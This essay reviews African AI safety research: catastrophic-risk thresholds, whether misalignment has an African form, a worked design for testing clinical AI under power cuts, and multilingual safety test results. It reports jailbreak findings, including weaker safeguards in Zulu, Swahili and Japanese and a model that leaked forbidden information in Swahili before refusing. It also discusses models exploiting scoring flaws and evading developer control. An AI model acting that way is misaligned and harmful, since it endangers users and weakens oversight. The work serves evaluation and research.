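OpenAI uses a much lower figure to comply with the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and says that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

Ireri and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy and give its threshold for catastrophic risk as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect ten days after they posted their paper, has no such figures. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, but its change notes up to version 3.3 in May (Anthropic,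 2026) mention no new definition. The newer wording strengthens the African complaint, because a disaster that ruined one small country would not obviously destabilise any global system.

California's SB 53 sets a lower threshold. The bill, as reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one where a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A California State Assembly committee analysis adds that the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes these as helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful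 human oversight, and evading the developer's control.

Ireri and colleagues use the original threshold in New York's RAISE Act, which was 100 deaths or $1 billion (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York and California now share one definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

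| Text | Casualties | Money | Conditions on cause and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands killed or gravely injured | 5% of a country's GDP | Would not have happened without frontier AI; sudden |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Novel; immediate or irreversible |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | Material contribution; single incident |
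| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No figure | No figure | None given |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Material contribution; single incident |

The American laws set lower thresholds than Ireri and colleagues' definition, but they cover fewer routes to harm. Suppose an AI tool gave the same wrong advice in hundreds of clinics during an epidemic and thousands of patients died. California's definition would probably not apply, because nobody would have built a weapon or committed a crime, and the tool would not have escaped anyone's control. Ireri and colleagues' definition could apply, because it is not limited to particular kinds of model behaviour or to a single incident.

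### The arithmetic of the 5% rule

Ireri and colleagues object to fixed sums of money because economies differ so much in size. They imagine a catastrophe that causes $200 billion of damage. That would be more than a year and a half of output for Kenya, whose GDP is about $130 billion, but less than 6% of a year's output for the UK, whose GDP is about $3.6 trillion.

| Country | Annual GDP | A $200 billion loss as a share of GDP | A $1 billion loss as a share of GDP | 5% of GDP |
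|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | $3.6 trillion | 5.6% | 0.03% | $180 billion |
| Kenya | $130 billion | 154% | 0.8% | $6.5 billion |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | 24,300% | 122% | $41 million |

They also compare foreign reserves. Kenya has about $10 billion and the UK about $175 billion, so they calculate that the UK could spend its reserves and borrow the remaining $25 billion. Reserves are a poor guide to recovery because countries hold them mainly to pay for imports and support their currencies, and a British government would normally rebuild with taxes and borrowing. The shares of GDP are enough to support the argument.

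The $200 billion example understates the problem because a given cyberattack would probably cost fewer dollars in Kenya than in the UK, where people have more property and income to lose. A disaster could therefore ruin Kenya without costing $200 billion, and an evaluator using the companies' threshold would not count its economic damage as severe.

For the UK, the 5% rule gives $180 billion, close to the "hundreds of billions" in the *Preparedness Framework*, so the rule changes little for a large, rich economy. In effect, it gives smaller countries the same protection, relative to their size, that the companies' figure already gave the UK.

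The 5%-of-GDP rule is often less protective than the American laws, though. A $3 billion loss in Kenya would be three times California's $1 billion threshold but less than half of 5% of Kenya's GDP. The 5% rule sets a threshold below $1 billion only for economies smaller than $20 billion. Evaluators in Nairobi could reasonably use whichever threshold is lower.

The rule also treats each country separately, even though the framework emphasises how failures spread. An AI failure that cost ten neighbouring countries 4% of GDP each would not reach the threshold in any of them, but the region would find it much harder to recover than if only one country had been affected.

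Ireri and colleagues chose a 5% threshold because they judged it low enough for a country to recover and high enough to exclude ordinary losses. They call the exact level debatable and offer no data on how countries have recovered from losses of different sizes.

They do not scale the casualty threshold. Two thousand deaths would be nearly 1% of the population of São Tomé and Príncipe, which has about 250,000 people, but only about 0.001% of Nigeria's, which has more than 200 million. In São Tomé and Príncipe, a loss of $41 million would count as critical harm, while the deaths of several hundred people would not. There is a good moral reason for using one number, since a death matters equally wherever it happens. But the argument for scaling the economic threshold was about a country's ability to recover, and losing 1% of the population would also damage that.

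### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

After setting the threshold, Ireri and colleagues use three terms from research on global catastrophes to describe how a risk could reach it. A hazard is a source of danger, such as a person who wants to misuse a model. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do harm. Exposure is the extent to which people and systems come into contact with the hazard.

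Ireri and colleagues illustrate hazard, vulnerability and exposure with malaria. In 2021 malaria was the fourth most common cause of death in Africa but not among the top five on any other continent. From 1955 to 1966, the World Health Organization led a global eradication campaign that relied on sustained spraying and adapted its methods little from place to place. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa. In their account, the hazard was the same everywhere, but Africa had weaker public health systems (the vulnerability) and many affected areas without good services (the exposure). Controlling the disease might have worked better there than trying to eliminate it.

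The example illustrates a portability gap well, because planners extended methods from early local successes to places with different conditions. It separates the three terms less well, because the main malaria-carrying mosquitoes in tropical Africa are unusually efficient at spreading the disease between people, so the hazard was arguably worse there too. AI hazards could also differ between places. If a model follows dangerous instructions more readily in Hausa than in English, for example, better clinics or courts would not remove that hazard.

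Low use of AI also complicates the case for severe AI risk in Africa today, because it limits the number of people a faulty system can reach directly. But Ireri and colleagues expect adoption to accelerate, and they point out that AI can harm people who do not use it, for example when somebody generates false stories with a model and spreads them by radio, text message or word of mouth.

This indirect route is one of the better candidates for a risk distinctive to Africa. In a country with ethnic tensions, a group could use a model to write incitement in several local languages and broadcast it to people who have no internet access and no easy way to check it. But low internet access and ethnic conflict also occur together elsewhere, as in Myanmar. Rwandan radio broadcasters also helped incite the 1994 genocide without AI, so an evaluator would have to show that a model made a decisive difference.

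### Amplification and suddenness

Ireri and colleagues call frontier AI an amplifier, meaning that it makes an existing danger do more harm. They count a risk as severe only if the critical harm would not have occurred without the AI system. Lawyers use a similar "but-for" test to decide liability. This requirement is stricter than the "materially contribute" standard in California and New York, under which a model could be one important cause of a disaster that might have happened anyway.

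Applied literally, the test is hardest to meet where people are already in the most danger. Suppose "thousands" means at least 2,000 deaths. If an epidemic would have killed 1,500 people anyway and bad advice from an AI system causes another 1,000 deaths, the harm qualifies, because the total passes 2,000 only with the deaths caused by AI. If a worse epidemic would have killed 5,000 people anyway and bad AI advice causes another 3,000 deaths, the harm does not qualify, because the total would have passed 2,000 without AI. Counting only the additional deaths would solve this problem.

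Ireri and colleagues defend the strict test as a way to concentrate resources on the main source of risk. However, a harm can have several but-for causes. If patients die because an AI tool gave bad advice and a power cut kept a nurse from checking it, either a better tool or reliable electricity would have saved them. Both the bad advice and the power cut pass the but-for test, so the test doesn't help decide which is cheaper to fix.

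The last condition is suddenness. The harm must come quickly enough to seem disconnected from earlier events, because societies can more easily manage harm that builds up slowly. Ireri and colleagues set no maximum duration, but they accept harm spread over months and exclude harm spread over a decade. It is unclear whether an AI-related disaster lasting two or three years would qualify.

Their rule is narrower than OpenAI's, which requires a danger to be either immediate or irreversible, so a slow but permanent harm could meet OpenAI's condition but not theirs. The assumption that slow harm is easier to manage is also doubtful in countries with weak institutions, where a problem can grow for years because no regulator is monitoring it.

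Ireri and colleagues acknowledge that a framework built on amplification does not cover entirely new kinds of harm. They also do not test any single AI risk against all their conditions using estimated casualties or losses, though they survey forecasting and threat-modelling techniques that other researchers could use to do so. They have so far given criteria for recognising a severe African risk but have not shown that any particular risk meets them.

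### Whether misalignment has an African form

Misalignment needs separate treatment because the danger comes from the AI system itself. Ireri and colleagues divide model training into three parts and look for something specific to Africa in each.

The first part is optimisation, the mathematical process that adjusts a model to improve its score. It works the same way everywhere. A model that learns to exploit a flaw in its scoring will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London", as they put it.

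The second is the model's architecture, which makes a model more likely to learn some patterns than others. One result can be goal misgeneralisation, where a model competently pursues the wrong goal because that goal always coincided with the right one during training. For instance, if correct answers always pleased examiners, a model might learn to please examiners instead of answering correctly. This risk is not specific to Africa, because developers there use the same basic designs as developers elsewhere.

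The third is data, including data on people's preferences, which determine which outputs count as best. Ireri and colleagues accept that Africa differs here, but they argue that all human data are samples from one underlying distribution, because people everywhere share the same basic needs, abilities and drives. In their view, African data are a subset that partly overlaps with Western data. When a model trained mostly on one subset is used on another, the distributional shift exposes a fault the model already had. They conclude that Africa is more likely to expose universal failures than to create its own.

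The conclusion depends mostly on this step, and the argument for it is weak. Anyone can describe data from several groups as parts of one larger distribution, however different the groups are, so the description doesn't settle how much they differ, which is the point at issue. The same reasoning would imply that no language, profession or age group could have a distinctive failure.

Ireri and colleagues cite Vladimir Vapnik's textbook on statistical learning for the idea of a single "true" distribution. Statistical learning theory usually assumes that the training data and the later data come from the same distribution, and its guarantees depend on that assumption. The theory does not establish that all human behaviour meets the assumption, and the guarantees no longer hold when the distribution shifts.

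A made-up example shows how a universal mechanism can still produce a very local failure. Suppose a model makes dangerous errors on 30% of requests in one African language and 2% of requests in all others. If that language makes up 1% of the test, the average error rate is:

(0.99 × 2%) + (0.01 × 30%) = 2.28%

An evaluator who saw only the average would think the model was nearly as safe as it is in the other languages. Any machine learning researcher would recognize the cause, but nearly everyone at risk would speak the same language.

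Ireri and colleagues define misalignment as a failure to follow human intent, which raises another difficulty because people with different values can have conflicting intentions. For example, a developer might train a model to treat a written deed as the best proof of who owns land. The model would then give poor advice to a farmer who holds land by custom and has no deed, even though it did what its developer wanted. More training data might not help, since somebody first has to decide which rule the model should follow.

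Ireri and colleagues would call this a universal specification problem, and they would have a point, since customary land ownership is also common in Papua New Guinea. The example supports their conclusion that there is no African class of misalignment, without relying on the claim that all human data come from one distribution.

They also argue that fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, adds nothing new, because any change in behaviour comes from familiar factors such as the objective and the data. Yet they warn earlier that known and unknown factors can combine to produce dangers nobody has anticipated. It is unclear why familiar factors could not also combine to produce an unfamiliar kind of misalignment when developers adapt a model for African users.

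The conclusion is still probably right. Nobody has described a mechanism of misalignment that could arise only in Africa, and the known ones are general. African researchers who study misalignment will therefore mostly do ordinary alignment research under conditions that others have neglected. Studying those conditions is valuable because if a model behaves well in English but badly in Amharic, its safety training was shallower than it looked. But fixing the failure in Amharic might not fix it in Quechua, so Ireri and colleagues overstate the case when they suggest that solving these problems in Africa means solving them for humanity at large.

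### The slow harms this definition excludes

Few of the harms in the 2025 agenda by Segun and colleagues would count as severe under these rules. Electronic waste and the loss of call-centre jobs build up over years. Even if automation suddenly destroyed Ghana's entire outsourcing business, the $200 million loss would be far below the roughly $4 billion that equals 5% of the country's GDP. Surveillance cameras and biased software can seriously damage people's rights, but that harm is neither mass death nor a large economic loss, and many of these systems do not use frontier AI. Election deepfakes might qualify if they set off large-scale killings that would not otherwise have happened.

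The papers also treat timing differently. Segun and colleagues' 2025 agenda separates immediate risks, which arise in the short term, from remote ones, which are long-term and potentially catastrophic. Ireri and colleagues' 2026 paper is most concerned with catastrophes that happen quickly and could come from systems already in use. These don't fit clearly into either of the 2025 categories. The 2026 definition also leaves out the everyday harms that make up most of the 2025 agenda.

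The two papers share three authors, so the disagreement is not between rival groups. Ireri and colleagues do not deny that slow harms matter, but suggest that they are better understood as effects of AI on society, to be studied with other methods. However, they ask evaluators to adopt their definition, and evaluators in Africa have little money for testing. A study of call-centre layoffs in Accra would be central to the 2025 agenda, but an evaluator who followed the 2026 paper would have no reason to fund it.

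## How to build a safety evaluation for African conditions

To pass the third test, African researchers need a technique that African conditions made necessary and that works when tried. Ireri and colleagues give the most detailed guidance on testing frontier models for African settings. An evaluator following it would choose a deployment, trace how it could lead to harm, pick a technique for studying that path, write realistic inputs, run the test within a budget and report the test's limits.

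### Choosing a deployment

The Gates Foundation and OpenAI's plan for 1,000 African clinics is a good candidate for a safety evaluation. Its $50 million covers funding, technology and technical support, and OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) sets a target date of 2028. AI tools would help health workers follow complicated guidelines and spend less time on paperwork. Rwanda is first, with tests in more than 50 clinics, according to Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026). Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria come later, according to Cullinan's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026). allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (July 2026) still described the 1,000 clinics as a plan.

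Rwanda is an unusually well-connected place to start an evaluation. Its technology minister, Paula Ingabire, said in January that about 97% of the population had internet access. At the same event, Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, warned that many African primary-care clinics have no internet connection and some have no power. A tool that proved safe in Rwanda could be unsafe elsewhere in Africa, so an evaluator should also test it under the conditions of a worse-equipped clinic.

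Suppose a rural clinic has one nurse on duty, a tablet, and an internet connection that fails whenever the power does. The nurse types in a patient's symptoms, and a model on a distant server suggests a diagnosis and treatment. A doctor at the district hospital can check the advice online. Power cuts are normal for such a clinic. According to an essay from Brookings, an American think tank, countries in sub-Saharan Africa average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America.

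### Tracing the path to harm

The hazard in this clinic is wrong or incomplete advice. The vulnerability is that the nurse cannot reach the doctor when the connection fails. Exposure depends on how many patients the system affects. If 1,000 clinics each saw 20 patients a day for 250 days a year, they would hold 5 million consultations a year. A low interpretation of the severe-risk threshold is 2,000 deaths or grave injuries. To reach it, the assistant would have to seriously harm a patient in one of every 2,500 consultations, or 0.04%.

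The evaluator can use this figure to judge how rare a dangerous failure can be and still matter. Scale is important because a clinic with 5,000 consultations a year would see only two such cases and might blame neither on the software.

### Picking a technique

Threat modelling is a structured way to work out how a system could come to harm. Military planners in Britain and the US developed early versions during the Second World War to anticipate what the enemy might do. Ireri and colleagues say the underlying question is still what an intelligent and determined adversary would do. That question doesn't fit the clinic well, because a power cut can cause harm without an adversary. Most of the four techniques that Ireri and colleagues survey don't require an adversary.

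Reference class forecasting predicts an outcome from what usually happened in similar cases. The evaluator chooses a set of past cases, finds out how often things went wrong and adjusts for whatever is new about AI. For the clinic, the cases might be earlier electronic record systems. If power cuts interrupted 8% of consultations that used those systems, 8% is a better starting estimate than the supplier's own. The technique counters optimism, but it works poorly when records are scarce or the technology has no close precedent.

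Structured expert elicitation turns specialists' judgements into probabilities. The organisers also ask questions whose answers they already know, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. Ireri and colleagues recommend a hybrid version for Africa, in which Western AI specialists would estimate what a model can do, and African health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts would estimate what would happen locally.

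In the clinic, an AI specialist might estimate that the model omits an important warning in 2% of replies, and a district nurse might estimate that the doctor is unreachable 30% of the time. If the two problems were unrelated, an unchecked omission would occur in 0.6% of consultations. But they could easily be related, for example if the hardest cases arrive at night, when the doctor is at home. Dividing the work between two groups of experts makes this easy to miss, because neither group is asked about both problems.

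In scenario planning, evaluators describe several plausible futures and check whether a proposed response would work in each. One might be a week without power during a cholera outbreak, and another a change in malaria guidelines that never reached the model. Nurses and patients can supply details in workshops. The technique gives no probabilities, so it is better for finding risks than for ranking them.

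System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part is broken. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages. First, the analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. Second, the analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system. Third, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands or advice that could lead to a hazard. Fourth, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might occur.

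Ireri and colleagues match these techniques to five conditions that are common in African countries:

| Condition | Recommended technique | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Little money | Reference class forecasting and scenario planning | Researchers can do both from a desk with public data |
| Poor internet access | Scenario planning | It can follow harm to people who never use AI, for example through radio or text messages |
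| Few technical experts | Hybrid expert elicitation, with scenario workshops | Remote AI specialists and local specialists supply what the other group lacks |
| Weak state capacity | STPA | Absent or slow regulators are failures of control |
| Conflict | Hybrid threat modelling | It combines techniques and takes in grievances, armed groups and the standing of the security forces |

Hybrid threat modelling, an addition to the four main techniques, has the least support. Ireri and colleagues cite only one source for its description, a web page from Practical DevSecOps, a company that trains security staff.

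The table is also hard to use because the conditions usually occur together. STPA suits weak states, but *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that it takes a lot of labour and needs experts, which countries with weak states often lack. Reference class forecasting takes little work only if good records already exist. Ireri and colleagues partly deal with this by advising researchers to begin with light assessments and go deeper only where a risk could cross the severity threshold. For the clinic, that could mean a one-day workshop with nurses followed by an STPA of one small part of the system.

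Their most useful adaptation of STPA is to multiply each safeguard's effectiveness by the chance that anyone will put it in place. If a software update would prevent 90% of a certain kind of error but only 30% of clinics installed it, it would prevent about 27% of those errors across the programme.

### An unsafe control action and its test

The assistant's advice to the nurse is a control action. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a control action can be unsafe if it is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too prolonged or stopped too early. Advice that stops too early is a particular danger in a clinic with unreliable power.

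Suppose a feverish child tests positive for malaria. The model's reply gives the drug and dose for an ordinary case, then warns that a child who has had convulsions or cannot drink needs urgent referral to hospital. The power fails before the warning arrives, and the nurse's tablet, running on its battery, shows only the drug and dose. The nurse takes this for the whole answer, hands over the medicine and sends a severely ill child home.

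The model's answer was correct, and the tablet displayed everything it received. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of accident, in which every component works properly but conditions around the system still produce an unsafe control action.

The evaluator saves the model's complete replies, cuts each one at four points and checks whether a nurse who acted on the fragment could harm the patient. Grading only complete replies would miss this risk. Two possible repairs are to put the danger signs first or to hide the advice until all of it has arrived. Ireri and colleagues recommend fail-safe designs like these because a clinic can't rely on a person being available to step in.

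### Writing realistic inputs

Test questions should look like what health workers would enter. Ireri and colleagues want evaluators to include mixed languages, poor connections and the way staff already make decisions. In Rwanda, Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the AI and open data company Digital Umuganda, told reporters that tools that did not work in Kinyarwanda would be a serious barrier to effective care. Rwandan community health workers follow preset questions in a smartphone record system, according to PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*. Their inputs may therefore be short, and a test made of long, fluent case histories could be unrealistic in any language.

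Each case should also list the drugs and tests the clinic has. Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting* describes a pilot of the medical AI tool OpenEvidence and points out that advice is useless if it relies on a drug or test that is approved in the US but that the clinician doesn't have.

The evaluation could also test for four risks of clinical AI in Africa that Gitau (2025) identifies in *Legally Mandated Pre-Deployment Evaluations*, a bachelor's thesis at Strathmore University Law School in Nairobi. A model may misinterpret what a patient says in a local language, overlook a reaction between a prescribed drug and a traditional remedy, misdiagnose people whose genetic variation is missing from its training data, or fail to recognise a neglected tropical disease. All four risks come from biased data, so testing for them would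 complement the power-cut test.

A modest evaluation might use 250 patient cases, each written in Kinyarwanda, English and a mixture of the two. It could present every version both with a complete record and with the latest results missing. Running each of these prompts five times, because a model's answers vary, would produce 7,500 replies.

Inspect, free software from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets a researcher define the questions, how the model receives them and how answers are scored, then repeat the same test on different models. The researcher must still write the cases and add the code that cuts replies short. Ireri and colleagues warn that such tools do not by themselves solve the shortage of local languages and data.

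### What the test costs

Ireri and colleagues estimate that a project needing 50 million output tokens (the pieces of text that models produce) at $10 per million could cost $6,000 a month. At that price, 50 million tokens cost $500. They say their figure excludes input tokens, extra models and troubleshooting, so those costs cannot explain the difference. Their footnote gives no calculation and cites only the home page of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. They may have given a yearly total as a monthly one, since $6,000 is twelve times $500.

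Their price is from early 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones they name, such as GPT-5.2. An evaluator working in December 2026 should use the current price of the model the clinic will run. The conclusion is not very sensitive to the price, because 50 million tokens would cost $6,000 only if the price reached $120 per million.

The error matters most when a group is deciding whether to buy its own machines. Ireri and colleagues estimate that hardware for a mid-sized open model, which anyone can download and run, costs $4,500 to $9,000. If a group were really paying $6,000 a month, a $4,500 machine would pay for itself in less than a month, but at $500 a month it would take nine months. For the largest open models, their minimum is $40,000, or more than six years of $500 bills.

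The clinic test would use far fewer than 50 million output tokens. The estimate below assumes $10 per million output tokens, $2 per million input tokens and $25 an hour for staff with clinical training. A second model, the judge, grades each complete reply and its four fragments.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and records sent to the assistant | 7,500 at 4,000 tokens | $60 |
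| The assistant's replies | 7,500 at 1,000 tokens | $75 |
| Grading by the judge model | 37,500 texts, with 1,000 tokens in and 100 out | $113 |
| Writing the cases in each language version | 250 cases at 2 hours | $12,500 |
| Clinicians' checks on the judge | 750 replies at 5 minutes | $1,563 |
| Total | | About $14,300 |

Paying people accounts for about 98% of this total. Kinyarwanda text often takes more tokens than the same text in English, but even if the model bill tripled, it would still be under $750. Ireri and colleagues concentrate on model fees and hardware, which matter more in tests where AI agents work for hours on each task. For a clinical test like this one, a small research group would save more by finding nurses willing to write cases than by finding a cheaper model.

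One of their suggestions for saving money is tiered testing, in which a small, cheap model sorts the material and a stronger model sees only the difficult part. The small model should help with grading, not stand in for the clinic's assistant, because its own answers would be weak evidence of how a different model behaves. It will also miss some dangerous replies. Suppose 100 of the 7,500 replies are dangerous and the small model flags 80. None of the other 20 would reach the stronger model unless the evaluator also sent it a random sample of the replies that passed. Clinicians could be the final tier, since their time is the most expensive.

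Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing its parameters, or internal numbers, less precisely. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter but only 35 at four bits. This lets mid-sized models run on cheaper machines. Ireri and colleagues also hope to run frontier-class open models on consumer hardware this way, but a model with 671 billion parameters would need about 168 gigabytes even at two bits, far more than an ordinary graphics card holds.

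A quantised (compressed) model may also behave differently from the original, so its test results may not carry over to a clinic that uses the full model online. This isn't a problem if the clinic will run the same quantised version, and a clinic with a poor connection might well prefer a model that runs on site.

Many researchers lack access to even these modest machines. Brookings cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform, in which 1% had graphics processors on site, 4% paid for them through the cloud, and the other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools. Getting access to models can also be hard. Sienka Dounia, who co-wrote the Ireri paper, said in a January 2025 interview for the essay that requests for access met with scepticism. The essay suggests that African groups should specialise in tests that developers need and cannot easily run themselves, such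 as tests in African languages, and offer that expertise in return for access.

### What a clean result would prove

The 7,500 replies would involve only 250 patients. If none of those cases produced a dangerous reply, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.2% (3 divided by 250, a common statistical rule for the upper limit at 95% confidence). That is 30 times the 0.04% rate that would cause 2,000 serious injuries or deaths in a year. The 1.2% limit also assumes the cases are a random sample of the clinic's patients, which they rarely are.

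The evaluator would need about 7,500 different cases to rule out a rate of 0.04%. At the same price per case, writing them would cost $375,000. The funders could afford this, since it is less than 1% of the $50 million budget for the clinics, but few independent researchers could. A small test can find common failures and bad designs, but it cannot rule out a severe risk. Its report should therefore give the number of different patients as well as the number of replies, along with the model version, the languages and the clinic conditions it covered.

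### Making the test compulsory

The guidance above is voluntary, so OpenAI or a clinic's managers could ignore all of it. Gitau argues that African governments should make such testing a legal condition for using advanced AI in clinical medicine. Developers have a commercial reason to play down safety problems, and poorly funded regulators cannot negotiate separate terms with each company.

Under Gitau's proposal, developers would test their systems on representative local data and send the results to a government agency. This requirement would apply both to companies that build general models and to companies that adapt them for clinics. The agency would check the reports, grant licences for limited periods and audit the systems in use. It could also fine companies or withdraw their licences. Independent testing firms, supported by grants and tax breaks, would do some of the work.

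Gitau is inconsistent about what the agency's approval would mean. At one point, the agency certifies only that the developer followed the right process, and Gitau wants the law to say that approval does not guarantee safety. Later, the agency certifies the system as "safe for deployment". The difference matters to the nurse because a developer could follow every required step and still build a system whose advice becomes dangerous when the power fails. This is a particular concern because the examples of required tests cover languages, diseases, traditional medicine and genetics, but not electricity or internet access.

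Governments would also have to collect anonymised health data and share it with developers, who could go to court if officials withheld it without a legitimate reason. The data would help evaluators write better test cases, but the right to go to court could let a large foreign company sue a health ministry that is struggling to keep records. Gitau says governments need only do their best, which would leave judges to decide how much effort is enough.

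### How such tests go wrong

Local data may arrive too late. Community health workers in Rwanda used to keep paper registers that captured only about 5% of relevant patient data, according to The New Times' *Rwanda to benefit from Bill Gates 50m AI healthcare initiative*. Digital records are replacing the registers, but an evaluator who waited for several years of good data would miss the 2028 target date. Ireri and colleagues describe a choice between accurate tests that come too late and quick tests that rely on rough substitutes.

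Almost all of the estimated cost is for writing the cases, and running them again on a new model would cost about $250 plus the clinicians' checks. A group could therefore start with a few dozen cases, publish early results and add cases as records improve. It should keep some cases private, since developers might otherwise train on them.

Translation causes a less visible failure. A translator can turn an American case into perfect Kinyarwanda but leave in a blood test that no rural clinic offers. The translation may also be tidier than what a busy nurse would type. If the model under test does the translation, the wording may be unusually easy for it to understand, which would inflate its scores. Health workers should therefore write at least some cases in the language they use at work.

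Choosing experts because they are easy to reach can distort an estimate just as badly. Suppose five doctors from a city hospital with a generator each put the chance of losing power during a consultation at 1%, while a rural nurse puts it at 20%. A simple average gives 4.2%, which may be far too low for the nurse's clinic. Scoring the experts on test questions about rural power supplies would give the nurse's estimate more weight, but only if the organisers had invited the nurse. Where experts are scarce, Ireri and colleagues suggest turning to respected local research centres. That could also leave out rural experts, because such centres are often in large cities.

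### Whether any of the steps are new

Most of the procedure comes from elsewhere. STPA grew out of safety engineering and is most common in fields such as aviation. Researchers have applied it to frontier AI since 2024, though *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026) said they had begun only recently. Inspect is British, and Gitau's legal scheme borrows from American drug and aviation regulators and the EU's AI Act. Ireri and colleagues present their own work as adaptation, and they cite a 2023 review of risk assessment at AI companies for the hybrid form of expert elicitation.

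The closest thing to a method shaped by African conditions predates this literature and comes from cybersecurity rather than AI safety. Ireri and colleagues cite a 2020 conference paper in which Kaberuka and Johnson adapted STPA-Sec, a security version of STPA, to manage risks in Rwandan health care. The paper shows that conditions in an African country can prompt changes to a method.

Giving safeguards less weight when the state is less able to carry them out is more plausibly new in AI safety. Engineers already estimate the chance that a valve or an alarm will fail when needed, so this extends a familiar idea to ministries and regulators. But Ireri and colleagues do not test it on a real system or explain how to turn a measure of state capacity into a probability.

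The work therefore doesn't yet pass the test on methods. A team could change that by running something like the cut-off test in real clinics and finding dangers that ordinary evaluations missed. Even then, the technique would be just as useful in rural Nepal, where clinics also lose power, so it might belong more to the study of AI under unreliable infrastructure than to an African field.

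## What tests in African languages and clinics have found

To pass the fourth test, African research needs measured results that work elsewhere had not predicted. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that the safeguards in GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, were much weaker in Zulu than in English. They found the same weakness in other low-resource languages, meaning languages with little digital text for training and testing models. Because this gap is already known, newer tests need to show more than its existence, such as how big it is in current models, what causes it, or whether it hurts anyone.

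### Kiswahili in the international joint test

In early 2025, government safety institutes tested two AI models in ten languages, including Kiswahili (Swahili). *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results. Singapore's institute led the work and ran the models. Japan and the UK helped lead it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Kenya, which belongs to the network behind the exercise, supplied a team that graded the Kiswahili replies and wrote the analysis of them. One team member, Stephanie Kasaon, also co-wrote the papers by Segun and colleagues and by Ireri and colleagues.

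The testers translated 699 English prompts, though some languages got only part of the set. Of these prompts, 251 were attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The rest dealt with privacy, violent crime, other crime and intellectual property. The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone can download. Vij and colleagues call them Model A and Model B without saying which is which. A third model and human speakers of the language graded each reply, and the humans' verdict was final.

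A reply counted as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. On average across languages, 85.1% of Model A's replies and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable, and results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English. Kiswahili results were weakest on trick prompts, where only about half the replies from at least one model were acceptable. The two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. For a Kenyan company, the choice of model could therefore matter more than the language its customers use.

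Kenya's team found replies that mixed Swahili with English, repeated the question or answered a different one. In some cases, a model gave part of the forbidden information in Swahili before refusing, but refused outright in English.

Similar problems appeared in languages with plenty of text. In Japan's own analysis, the trick prompts worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese but only 26.3% in English. Japanese has an enormous amount of digital text, so a shortage is unlikely to explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that developers do most of their safety training in English. But English was not always the safest language. On privacy, Model B's acceptability rate was about 14% lower in English than in its best language.

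These results come from one run per language with few graders, and both models date from 2024.

### Ten African languages and newer models

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Its two lead authors work at Saarland University in Germany, and most of its authors belong to Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages.

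AfriGuard has about 2,000 items per language, while the African benchmarks that came before it typically have only a few hundred. Tassallah Abdullahi and colleagues published one of these, UbuntuGuard, in 2026. Azime and colleagues describe it as a set of hostile queries in several African languages, tied to written safety policies. Another, TukaBench, uses African settings to test whether people can get round a model's safeguards, and includes harmless requests that the model should answer.

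Azime and colleagues also address Abdullahi and colleagues' concern that ready-made safety categories may not suit African settings. They developed ten categories of their own, based partly on a white paper by Segun and colleagues. Segun is also one of AfriGuard's authors. This is an early sign of African researchers building on each other's work.

Grok 3, a model from the American company xAI, wrote AfriGuard's prompts. It created scenarios set in particular African countries, then wrote two harmless and two harmful requests for each, so a model being tested can't do well by refusing every question about a subject such as ethnic tension. Three native speakers labelled each request as safe or unsafe. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and annotators corrected them. Every prompt also exists in English, so a tester can change the language while keeping the subject the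 same.

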